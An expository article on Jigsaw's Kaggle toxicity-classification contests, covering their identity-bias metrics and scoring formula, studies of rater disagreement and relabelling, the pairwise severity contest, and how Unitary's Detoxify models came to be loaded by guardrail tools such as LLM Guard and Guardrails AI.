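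Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to a toxic comment about Muslims, 0.8 to a harmless comment about Muslims, 0.7 to a toxic comment about something else and 0.1 to a harmless comment about something else. The subgroup AUC is 1 because the toxic comment about Muslims scores higher than the harmless one, and the BNSP AUC is also 1. But the BPSN AUC is 0 because the harmless comment about Muslims scores higher than the toxic comment about something else. Any threshold low enough to flag both toxic comments also flags the harmless comment about Muslims.

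The first version of Perspective's toxicity model had almost exactly this fault. On the template sentences containing "homosexual", Borkan and colleagues measured a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.0 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A later version, trained with the extra harmless text, raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

The repair worked less well on real comments. It helped with those under 100 characters, but the two versions differed little across comments of all lengths. This is roughly what one would expect, because Jigsaw had added most of the harmless text as short passages, where the imbalance was worst. Scores for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people were still skewed towards toxicity.

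### One score from nine groups

A contest needs a single number, and this one had 28 to combine: the overall AUC and three more for each of nine groups. The groups were men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Black people, white people, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. The grading code in mlebench, a benchmark in which OpenAI has AI agents attempt old Kaggle contests, sets out the formula:

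score = ¼ AUC + ¼ M(subgroup) + ¼ M(BPSN) + ¼ M(BNSP).

M is a power mean of one measure over the nine groups, with an exponent of −5:

M(m) = ((m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5).

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average. As the exponent falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest of the nine values. An exponent of −5 lies between these extremes, so groups with low scores affect the mean more than groups with high scores.

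If eight groups score 0.95 and the ninth scores 0.80, the ordinary average is 0.933 and the power mean is 0.924. The table shows how much a team in this position would gain by improving one group on one of the three measures.

| Change | Power mean | Gain in contest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9236 | – |
| One strong group, from 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.9245 | 0.0002 |
| The weak group, from 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.9262 | 0.0006 |
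| The weak group, from 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.9500 | 0.0066 |

A small improvement in the weak group raises the score about 2.8 times as much as the same improvement in a strong one. Bringing the weak group up to the level of the others adds 0.0066, compared with 0.0042 if Jigsaw had used ordinary averages. The 0.0066 gain is larger than the gap between fourth place (0.947) and 208th (0.942) in CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019).

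Small groups often get the extra weight, and their AUCs are also the least certain. *MAFIA* (2024), which reused the contest score, counts 1,065 test comments about gay or lesbian people. If 28% of them were toxic, as in the training data, a subgroup AUC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.015. After averaging, an error of that size changes the contest score by less than 0.001, which matters only between entries with nearly equal scores.

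### How the leading teams scored

Recurrent networks had dominated in 2018, but by 2019 entrants could start from transformers already trained on huge collections of text. Transformers are networks that relate every word in a text to the others. The third-placed team's code, published by sakami0000 as *kaggle_jigsaw*, used two of them, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. Packt's *Transformer-based solution* describes an entry submitted after the deadline that combined two sizes of BERT with GPT-2 and a fourth transformer, XLNet. It scored 0.94656, enough for the top ten, compared with the winning score of 0.94734.

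A small BERT model on its own scored 0.94295, which was about good enough for 208th place. As in 2018, combining models in an ensemble added only a few thousandths to the score of one good model.

Three-quarters of the score came from the bias measures, so choosing a strong model was only part of the work. In *jigsaw-toxic-bias-reduction*, yurayli, a competitor who finished in the top 5%, lists a custom loss or sample weighting as "required" for reducing bias. A loss is the penalty that a model learns to minimise during training, and giving some comments more weight increases the penalty for errors on them. This is good evidence that at least some successful entrants designed their training around the contest's scoring formula, though it doesn't show how much the winner gained that way.

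Vaidya and colleagues published a version of this approach using the contest data. They tripled the weight of harmless comments that mention an identity, which lowers the scores of those comments and should raise the BPSN AUC. They also trained their network to predict which groups each comment mentioned, so that it might learn to separate the mention from the abuse. The power mean of its subgroup AUCs was 0.9407, against 0.9325 for the best of the simpler networks, while the overall AUC rose only from 0.9697 to 0.9709. The gain was therefore mostly in the subgroup scores, as the researchers intended. Since they introduced the weights and the second task together, either could be responsible.

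Sample weighting is a legitimate way to raise the contest score, because Jigsaw wrote the formula to encourage this kind of effort. But a team can also raise it without making its model any better at separating toxic comments about a group from harmless ones. If the team lowers the toxicity score of every comment that mentions the group by the same amount, the subgroup AUC stays the same, the BPSN AUC rises and the BNSP AUC falls. This raises the contest score whenever false alarms are the larger problem, as they were for most of these groups.

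An experiment by Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, shows how such an exchange can work. They trained one BERT model on 360,975 ordinary contest comments and another on the same number with nearly all identity references removed. They published the AUCs for each group but not the contest score, which the formula gives as follows:

| Measure | Trained with identity comments | Trained without them |
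|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| Subgroup AUC (power mean) | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| BPSN AUC (power mean) | 0.899 | 0.941 |
| BNSP AUC (power mean) | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Contest score | 0.934 | 0.936 |

Bikkanur and Zorian concluded that a model needs to be trained on comments about these groups, because the second model was worse at separating abuse from harmless talk within most of them. They called its advantage on BPSN "cheap" because it had rarely been trained on such comments and tended to classify them as harmless. Yet the second model scores about 0.002 higher under the contest formula, which applied the same equal weights to every entrant. A website mainly worried about silencing gay users might accept worse separation within groups in exchange for better BPSN, but one worried about abuse of gay users might not.

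### Errors the score misses

All four parts of the score are AUCs, so bias doesn't lower the score if every toxic comment still ranks above every harmless one. If harmless comments about a group all score 0.45, other harmless comments score 0.10, and every toxic comment scores at least 0.70, all the AUCs are perfect. But a site that removes comments scoring above 0.4 would remove every harmless comment about the group and no other harmless comments. With a threshold of 0.5, it would remove no harmless comments at all.

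Borkan and colleagues proposed another measure to address this limitation, the average equality gap, but the contest formula did not include it. For harmless comments, it is the chance that a comment about the group scores higher than one from the background, minus one half. Zero means that neither kind tends to score higher, and 0.5 means that comments about the group always do. In a simulated case much like the one above, all three AUCs were at least 0.99, while the average equality gap was 0.42.

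The omission can change which model looks fairest. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) compared several ways of training a classifier, using 13 identity groups. Fine-tuned models scored best on accuracy, subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC, but not on the equality gap for harmless comments. The bias AUCs partly measure accuracy, so a better classifier can appear less biased even if it gives one group's harmless comments higher toxicity scores than everyone else's.

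Khan lists 24 identity labels that raters could choose from, but the score also covered only nine of them. It left out transgender people, Hindus, Latinos and people with physical disabilities, although more than a fifth of the comments about transgender people were toxic. Jigsaw wanted enough examples of each identity for meaningful results, and may have considered 2,499 training comments about transgender people too few. A team could make its classifier worse for any of the omitted groups with almost no effect on its score.

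Even for the nine groups, the labels record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. Dixon and colleagues had designed their method for the common case in which nothing is known about the commenters. A classifier that gives high toxicity scores to harmless comments in African American English will lose some overall accuracy, but nobody can tell from the contest score whose comments it misjudged.

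These measures all treat the raters' majority as correct. Borkan and colleagues state this assumption and warn that it doesn't always hold. If raters tend to see toxicity in harmless remarks about Muslims, those remarks count as toxic comments about the group, and a model that reproduces the raters' labels gets better subgroup and BNSP AUCs than one that classifies the remarks correctly. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) treats bias from annotation as a separate problem from bias in which comments a dataset contains. The contest measures were a response to bias in which comments a dataset contains, and they can't detect bias from annotation.

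### Who used the measures afterwards

Researchers who study bias adopted the contest's metrics, which can be traced by the unusual names BPSN and BNSP and the exponent of −5. Garg and colleagues list the three AUCs and their power mean among the field's measures. Khan used them in 2023 to compare BERT with a simple linear model, and *MAFIA* used the whole contest score in 2024 to test a method for making language models less biased.

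*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) used the contest's score to test how quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, affects chatbots. As in the contest, overall AUC made up a quarter of the score and the bias measures made up three-quarters. Before quantization, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.741, Qwen-2.5-7B 0.744 and Gemma-7B 0.490. Quantization usually changed the first two scores by less than 0.01, though one method lowered Gemma's score by 0.073.

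All three scored far below the 2019 leaders, which were trained for this exact task. Bias against particular groups doesn't seem to be the main reason. Llama's bias component was 0.739, which implies an overall AUC of only about 0.75. It ranked toxic comments poorly in general, so its "fairness" score mostly measures accuracy.

OpenAI's benchmark reuses the formula, but its grading code rounds every prediction to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off, before calculating the AUCs. With only two possible scores, an AUC is the average of the share of toxic comments flagged and the share of harmless comments left alone. One of Vaidya and colleagues' recurrent networks had an overall AUC of 0.969, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged only 55% of toxic comments and about 1% of harmless ones. After rounding, its AUC would be about 0.77. Scores from this grader are therefore not comparable with the 2019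 leaderboard, and they depend on a fixed threshold, which Borkan and colleagues had set out to avoid.

Evaluations of guard models appear to have dropped the contest's bias measures altogether. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard model to a local linguistic setting, reports precision, recall, their combined F1 score, the false positive rate and the area under the precision–recall curve. *ExpGuard* (2026) compares its model with Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and others on calibration and on the share of harmful items each misses in each benchmark.

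A guard model usually answers with a word, "safe" or "unsafe", but calculating an AUC requires a score. *TWGuard* uses the probability that the model assigns to its first word as the score. The same method would yield subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs for any guard model whose probabilities are available, if someone labelled the test prompts by the groups they mention. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of chat models, argues that safety tests without results broken down by group will miss the communities that models protect least.

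## Who labelled the comments, and what relabelling found

Jigsaw's first two contests treated crowd workers' votes as the correct answers, so a team did well if it matched those votes closely, whether or not other people would have voted the same way. Several research groups have since examined how the voting worked, or have asked new people to judge the same or similar comments.

### What raters saw and were asked

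Raters saw each comment without the surrounding conversation. In the study of personal attacks that preceded the 2018 contest, Wulczyn and colleagues asked them, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Raters could answer that the comment attacked its recipient, attacked a third party, quoted someone else's attack, attacked in some other way, or was not an attack. The researchers had tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement.

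Workers first had to pass a test of ten questions. After that, one question in ten was a hidden test with a known answer, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 70%, which excluded about 2% of workers. In a blog post defending the data, Rob (2017) noted that regular workers would have seen hundreds of these hidden questions, and that each comment had ten raters rather than the usual three to five. Rob put the chance of deliberately bad or misinterpreted results at less than one in a million.

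These checks probably caught most careless work, but careful people still disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, was only 0.45. Wulczyn and colleagues note that this is typical of crowdsourced studies of online abuse.

The contest labels came from a similar exercise, in which 5,000 crowd workers rated Wikipedia comments for toxicity, according to Jigsaw. For the 2019 contest, raters used a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Jigsaw later released the individual ratings, which came from almost 9,000 people, usually three to ten per comment (VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*). Jigsaw asked for more ratings on the comments that raters disagreed on most.

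Both contests reduced the votes to yes or no for scoring. With few raters, chance can decide the label. If 40% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, the comment has a 37% chance of being labelled toxic by ten raters under the 2019 rule and a 52% chance with four, since a two-two tie counts as toxic. Asking more people about divisive comments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

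### Two versions of the definition

Hartmann and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while its 2017 instructions to raters required only one or the other. When friends trade insults in a thread they all enjoy, their comments are rude but unlikely to make anyone leave, so they count as toxic only under the rater instructions. A classifier trained on labels from those instructions learns a wider category than its users would expect from the public definition.

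Nobody can tell how many labels this changed, because raters gave a single answer without stating which condition they had in mind. The wording may also have varied over time. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later round of rating that used Jigsaw's template, and gives the public version of the definition.

The condition about leaving is also hard to apply, because a comment can drive away some readers and attract others. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, which found that removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them. However, Wulczyn and colleagues cite a Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 54% of people who had experienced harassment said they took part less afterwards. These findings can both be true if the targets of abuse leave while onlookers keep reading.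 But a rater who doesn't know which group "people" refers to will find it hard to judge whether they will leave.

### Counting every rater's opinion

A majority label is the same whether six out of ten people find a comment toxic or all ten do. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calculated how classifiers would score on the 2019 data if each rater's opinion counted as a separate correct answer.

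They first had to separate opinions from slips, because people sometimes answer the same question differently the second time. The data contained 100,696 ratings in which someone judged a comment they had already judged. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability

r = 2p(1 − p).

For comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, r was 0.291, which makes p about 0.176. For a comment with six votes for toxic and four against, Gordon and colleagues estimated that 54% of the votes were settled opinions that it was toxic, 28% were settled opinions that it was not, and 18% were slips. Without the slips, about two-thirds of the settled opinions were that the comment was toxic. They then drew ten settled opinions for each comment and compared a classifier's prediction with all ten.

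| Predictions | Compared with | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority label | Majority labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Always the majority label | Individual opinions | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Trained neural network | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Trained neural network | Individual opinions | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The recall of 0.494 in the second row means that when an annotator's settled opinion was that a comment was toxic, the majority had labelled it harmless about half the time.

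Gordon and colleagues sum up their result as a correction from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two figures come from different predictors. The 0.95 is the best published result on the task, probably measured by the contest's combined bias score, since the winning entry scored 0.947. The 0.73 is the score of a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label. For a single real model, a network built to a popular design from the contest forum, the score fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

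They also describe 0.73 as the highest score any classifier could reach. That limit is too low for AUC, which rewards graded scores. The imaginary classifier gives a score of 0 both to a comment that 40% of people find toxic and to one that nobody finds toxic. A model that gave them 0.4 and 0 would rank them correctly and earn a higher AUC. The result applies better to tools that must make one decision for everybody, the situation the researchers had in mind.

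The size of the correction is also uncertain. A second way of estimating slips gave a corrected AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734. Gordon and colleagues checked the main method on 577 comments that at least one person had rated three or more times. It closed only about a third of the gap between the uncorrected AUC and the one based on each person's most frequent answer. The method has little effect on some tasks, though. When the task was to choose which meaning of a word a sentence used, always predicting the majority label was still 99.7% accurate after the correction.

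Other researchers have found similar disagreement. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. Some of this disagreement was milder, with participants all finding a comment toxic but disagreeing about whether it was, for instance, a threat or an insult. That distinction matters for the 2018 contest, in which threats and insults each counted for a sixth of the score.

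For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic language in context, annotators reviewed and classified their disagreements. They had at first given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted them as equally right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment. Jigsaw's raters had no chance to discuss their answers, so some of their disagreement may also have been of this kind, although a question about whether something is toxic is less likely to have two right answers.

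### Raters from the groups concerned

A majority vote can overrule the people a comment is about. To see how often this happens, Goyal and colleagues, several of whom worked at Jigsaw, had three groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 comments from the 2019 data. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control group as neither. Five people from each group rated every comment, producing 382,500 ratings.

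On average, the groups hardly differed. The control group's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group. If the LGBTQ group had rated 20% of comments as toxic, the control group would have rated 19.3% as toxic. The difference between the control group and the African American group was even smaller and not statistically significant. The largest gap was for threats, where the control group's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American group.

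The groups differed more on single comments than in their overall averages, because the differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. On about 12% of comments, the control group's average rating differed from the African American group's by at least one point on the four-point scale. The control and LGBTQ groups also differed by that much on about 12% of comments. Four of the five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters marked a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour as toxic, but no control rater did.

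With five raters per group, however, some gaps this large would arise by chance. The study had no second control group to show how many, and the researchers chose their examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps. They report that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those with no gap. By design, two-thirds of the comments in the study mentioned one of the two groups, so large gaps seem to have been only slightly more common on these subjects than on others.

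Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each group's ratings. On the 2019 test comments, the classifier trained on the LGBTQ group's ratings had the lowest AUC of the three, 0.869, against 0.903 for the control group's. On HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, it had the highest, 0.792 against 0.746. It also had better BPSN AUCs for "queer" and "homosexual", so it was less likely to rank harmless sentences containing those words above abusive ones. General raters had labelled the 2019 test comments, which may explain why a classifier trained on one minority's judgements did worse on them.

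The study therefore supports asking members of a group about comments that mention them, but it doesn't establish whose answer to use when groups disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) leaves the developer to specify whose opinions a model should follow, much as a court selects a jury.

### Dialect and raters' beliefs

Raters may also misjudge a dialect they don't speak. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) examined several widely used datasets and found that tweets with signs of African American English tended to get higher toxicity ratings. Models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Raters who were told which dialect a tweet was in were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that better instructions could reduce the bias, though the evidence comes from tweets,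 not Jigsaw's comments.

Raters' political and social beliefs also affect their ratings, though the size of the effect depends on the text. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and posts in African American English as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). The scale accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the dialect posts. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

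In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, as in an ordinary labelling project. Conservative raters found the dialect posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with ratings by people high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with ratings by people low on it. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this comparison a pilot study.

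None of the posts came from the Jigsaw contests, and the researchers asked for personal impressions without giving a definition, which probably increased the differences between raters. Jigsaw's raters did have a definition. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, so outsiders cannot check whether their beliefs affected Perspective's labels in the same way.

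### Showing the preceding comment

Jigsaw's raters saw comments without the surrounding conversation, so they could not tell whether "you deserve it" was a friendly reply to news of a promotion or a cruel reply to news of an accident. In a 2020 study, Pavlopoulos and colleagues from Jigsaw and the Athens University of Economics and Business had raters judge comments from Wikipedia talk pages with and without the previous comment. According to Jigsaw's summary, the context made some comments seem more toxic and others less, and a significant subset of labels changed when raters couldn't see it. However, giving classifiers the context did not appear to improve them.

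*A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* reports controlled experiments in which raters judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they could see the context. This is consistent with the Jigsaw study, since judgements can change in both directions and still produce an overall rise. The proportion also varied with raters' gender, age and politics.

The lack of improvement in classifiers is weak evidence against using context. If the previous comment changes only a small share of labels, a model has few examples to learn the effect from, and learning it would barely raise the average score. Jigsaw and its collaborators later had raters judge 10,000 comments from the 2019 data again, this time with the previous comment in view, so that a model could learn to identify comments where context matters.

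### The severity contest

Jigsaw changed its labelling method for its fourth contest, which ran from 2021 to 2022. On the contest page, copied in *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, it accepted the criticism that majority votes discard meaningful information. It returned to Wikipedia comments, but now showed expert raters two at a time and asked which was more toxic. Two people who disagree about whether an insult is toxic may still agree that a death threat is worse. The method works less well when both comments are harmless, because people then often choose at random, as Jigsaw acknowledged.

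Entrants had to score about 14,000 comments. Their result was the share of raters' choices in which the comment the rater thought worse had the higher score, so guessing would produce about 50%. ROC AUC also counts correctly ordered pairs, but those pairs are built from separate yes-or-no labels, whereas these raters had compared comments directly. Since raters sometimes disagreed about a pair, no model could reach 100%. For example, if four out of five raters had agreed on every pair, the highest possible result would have been 80%.

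Jigsaw provided about 30,000 labelled pairs of comments for checking models but no training data, and suggested using data from its earlier contests. In *Which one is more toxic?*, Das, Saha and Das (2022) turned the six labels from 2018 into a severity score. A comment received 12 points for "severe toxic", 9 for "identity hate", 8 for "threat", 6 for "insult", 5 for "obscene" and 4 for "toxic". A comment labelled toxic, obscene and insulting therefore scores 15, while a threat with no other label except "toxic" scores 12. The weights are quite arbitrary, but their best model did slightly better with them than with Ruddit, a set of Reddit comments that people had ranked directly by offensiveness. One likely reason is that the 2018 comments, like those in Jigsaw's pairs, came from Wikipedia.

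| Entry | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Linear model based on fragments of words | 78.57% |
| Das and colleagues' official entry (145th of 2,301) | 79.84% |
| Their best single neural network | 80.16% |
| Their best ensemble, of five models (not entered) | 80.74% |
| Winning team, with 15 models | 81.39% |

As in 2018, a simple linear model came close to the winner, this time within three percentage points. The contest was meant to move away from majority labels, but many of its models learned severity from those labels.

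The rankings changed far more than in most Kaggle contests. maze508 (2022), who finished 40th, reports in *[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* that most of the top 50 rose more than 1,000 places from the public leaderboard to the private one. The public leaderboard used only 5% of the test data. Linear models scored better on it, while neural networks scored better on Jigsaw's labelled pairs, so teams that trusted the public scores were likely to choose the wrong models. maze508 added one linear model to three neural networks as a precaution, and estimates that this saved more than ten places. The reshuffle is consistent with the finding by Roelofs and colleagues that public scores are least reliable when test sets are very small or badly split.

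Pairwise choices also produced doubtful labels. Das and colleagues examined the 100 pairs where their best model's predictions most strongly contradicted the raters' choices. They thought the raters were wrong in 68 cases and the model in 3, and found the two comments equally toxic in the other 29. Because they were judging their own model and looked only at its most confident disagreements, the 68 cases are weak evidence of how common such errors were overall.

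No guardrail tool appears to have adopted pairwise severity. One probable reason is that ranking prompts by severity doesn't show which ones to block. A moderator with a long queue can use a ranking to start with the worst comments, but a guardrail has to block or allow each prompt. To set a threshold, the developer would still need people to judge which prompts are unacceptable.

### The case for majority labels

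Majority labels also take fewer judgments than rankings. The severity contest used several hundred thousand choices to rank about 14,000 comments, whereas ten yes-or-no votes on each would have taken 140,000. Ten votes on each of the 63 million Wikipedia comments in the attack study would have taken 630 million. Wulczyn and colleagues instead collected a little over a million and used their classifier to label the remaining comments.

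For some kinds of abuse, few people disagree with the majority view also. In Goyal and colleagues' study, the control group's average rating for threats and profanity differed from each of the other groups' by a full point on fewer than 1% of comments. Large gaps were less likely because both labels used a three-point scale and were probably rare, but there was little sign of serious disagreement between the groups.

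Majority labels are most defensible when a classifier only sorts comments and a person makes the decision, because a moderator can still approve a harmless comment that the classifier scored as too toxic. Jigsaw built a moderation tool for this purpose, which the New York Times used. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) trains a model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much raters would disagree about it. It measures agreement by how far the share of "toxic" votes is from one half, so a comment with five such votes out of ten is as contested as possible. A moderator could check the most contested comments first. A guardrail that blocks text automatically applies the predicted majority view to these comments too, without a moderator's review.

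## Detoxify and the guardrail packages that load it

The content-moderation company Unitary built Detoxify because nobody had published the models that won Jigsaw's first three contests. The library is free and scores text for toxicity with one line of code. Several guardrail packages now load its models, which were trained on contest data, so developers may be using them to screen a chatbot's prompts without ever having heard of Kaggle.

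### One model per contest

Detoxify has three main models, called "original", "unbiased" and "multilingual", for the contests of 2018, 2019 and 2020. Unitary started each from a transformer that Google or Facebook had already trained on general text, then trained it further on the contest's comments. Unitary used methods from the leading teams but not their models. According to its *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the engineers tried several transformers, and the best were those that leading entrants had already recommended on Kaggle. For the 2019 data, they also adapted the second-placed team's loss function, which penalises errors in predicting toxicity, with extra weight on comments that have identity labels, and separately penalises errors in predicting which groups a comment mentions.

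Hanu and Thewlis, in *Detoxify*, compare their models with the winning entries, using each contest's own metric (in percent):

| Contest | Winning entry | First Detoxify model | Current Detoxify model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 98.86 | 98.64 | 98.64 |
| 2019 | 94.73 | 93.64 | 93.74 |
| 2020 | 95.36 | 89.71 | 92.11 |

Detoxify comes very close to the winner of the 2018 contest, putting about 1.36% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with the winner's 1.14%. It beats the ensemble that finished 1,074th and scores just below the contest's best single model, which scored 98.69.

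The 2019 gap of about one percentage point is larger than it looks, since more than 200 teams scored at least 94.2. The lack of an ensemble probably explains less than half of the gap. Hanu and Thewlis point out that the winners combined many models, but a single small BERT model, entered after the deadline, reached 94.30. Unitary wanted something easy to use, and may have put less effort into the last percentage point than people competing for prizes.

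Unitary later added two smaller models based on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. They scored 98.28 on the 2018 contest and 93.36 on the 2019 one, each only about 0.3 points below the larger model.

### The 2020 multilingual contest

Jigsaw's third contest tested whether a model trained mostly on English comments could recognise toxicity in other languages. The training data came from the first two contests. The test set had 63,812 comments in French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, and the metric was ROC AUC for a single label, toxicity.

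Models such as XLM-RoBERTa, which Facebook trained on text in 100 languages, make this possible. A single network handles all the languages and tends to represent a word and its translations similarly. If it learns from English examples that a certain kind of insult is toxic, it can often recognise the same insult in Turkish. The transfer is imperfect, though, partly because English comments contain no examples of Turkish slang.

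The leading teams relied heavily on translation and pseudo-labelling to fill this gap. They machine-translated the English training comments and kept the original labels, which gave them toxic and harmless examples in every test language. But a translated insult may be milder than the original or something no native speaker would write. Pseudo-labelling helps with that problem because it adds the test comments to the training data, and these are real foreign-language text, even if their labels are only a model's guesses.

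Unitary trained its first multilingual model on translations of the 2018 comments, and in October 2021 replaced it with one also trained on translated 2019 comments. The new model scored 2.4 points higher but was still more than three points behind the winner. Unitary's published training steps don't include pseudo-labels for the test comments, which may account for part of the difference. If so, that part of the winner's lead would be of little use outside the contest.

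The first multilingual model also shows that a validation score can be optimistic. Hanu's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* reports a score of 91.66 on the validation comments that Jigsaw supplied, and notes that the test labels were not yet available. What appears to be the same model scored 89.71 on the test set.

The overall score hides large differences between languages. The current model's AUC is 97.2% for Turkish, 92.7% for Spanish and 89.2% for Italian. Given one toxic and one non-toxic comment, it scores the non-toxic one as more toxic almost 11% of the time in Italian and under 3% of the time in Turkish. The Turkish comments may have been easier to classify. Neither guardrail package discussed below uses the multilingual model by default, so a Spanish prompt goes to a classifier trained on English comments.

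### LLM Guard's toxicity scanner

LLM Guard is a free toolkit from the security company Protect AI. According to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, it has 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for responses, and developers choose which ones to run. The toxicity scanner has used Unitary's "unbiased" model since version 0.3.1, released in November 2023. The only reason Protect AI's *Changelog* gives for the switch is that the model is "better".

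The scanner's default threshold is 0.5. Protect AI uses the same model and default for chatbot responses as for users' prompts. A company might reasonably tolerate swearing from an angry customer but not from its own chatbot, and would then need a lower threshold for responses.

LLM Guard downloads the model from Hugging Face. Hanu warns that this copy gives different results from the one in the Detoxify library, and recommends the library. The Hugging Face page still lists the first version's score of 93.64, so LLM Guard's users probably don't have Unitary's September 2021 improvement. Two guardrails based on Detoxify can therefore give the same sentence different scores.

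LLM Guard can also miss an insult near the end of a long prompt if it scans the whole text at once. Since version 0.3.1, it has cut off text that exceeds a model's maximum length, which for this type of model is 512 word fragments, or somewhat under 400 English words. Scanning sentence by sentence avoids the cutoff but takes longer.

Protect AI no longer maintains the toolkit. Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that Palo Alto Networks bought the company, that the last release came out in May 2025, and that Protect AI archived the code on 9 July 2026. Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product, but Cankurt also reports that Protect AI has stopped maintaining both the code and its models on Hugging Face. Users can still install the package, and an active fork, *LLM Guard Rails*, keeps the toxicity scanner.

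Ben warns that LLM Guard's models will never be retrained. This is a serious weakness in a scanner for prompt attacks or leaked passwords, but it matters less for the toxicity scanner, because Unitary's model was already dated when Protect AI adopted it. That model was trained on comments written no later than 2017, when Civil Comments closed. Unitary still maintains Detoxify and updated it for current versions of Python in October 2026, but its list of updates includes no new trained model since October 2021.

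### Why developers chose it

Detoxify was free and available, whereas anyone who wanted a winning Kaggle ensemble would have had to rebuild it. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. It runs on the developer's own computers, so prompts don't have to go to another company and there is no charge per check.

The "unbiased" model is also small, with about 125 million parameters compared with billions in a typical guard model. Protect AI timed its scanner on a short prompt. The scanner averaged 86 milliseconds on an ordinary Amazon server, 34 after the model was converted to ONNX, a format that often runs faster, and about 5 on a graphics processor with the same conversion. On one AMD server it took 621 milliseconds. These figures are rough because Protect AI ran each test only five times, but a developer can evidently add the check without making users wait long.

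OPEA's *Toxicity Detection Microservice* compares the speed of a small classifier with that of a guard model. OPEA is an open-source project for building business AI systems, and its toxicity check uses a classifier that Intel trained on the 2019 contest data and ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. With up to 50 simulated users, the classifier had a median response time of 0.45 seconds on a normal processor, while Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, took 3.3 seconds on a specialised AI chip. The classifier's response times varied more, and its slowest response took 10 seconds, compared with 4.6 for Llama Guard. The test measured only speed, but a developer might prefer a small classifier for that reason even if a guard model made somewhat fewer errors.

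Other projects reuse Unitary's models in smaller ways. Open WebUI, a popular chatbot interface, has a set of add-ons called *Pipelines* whose examples include a Detoxify filter. *offline safety toxic bert*, uploaded to Hugging Face in 2026, reproduces Detoxify's label lists and training instructions. Each new copy makes it harder for users to tell which version of the model they have.

### Guardrails AI replaces the model and keeps the labels

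Guardrails AI published its ToxicLanguage validator in February 2024. "Validator" is the company's term for a single check, and this one checks text that a chatbot has written. Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language* (2024) lists seven labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. The text fails if the model's score for any label exceeds the threshold. The developer can have the validator remove either the offending sentences or the whole text.

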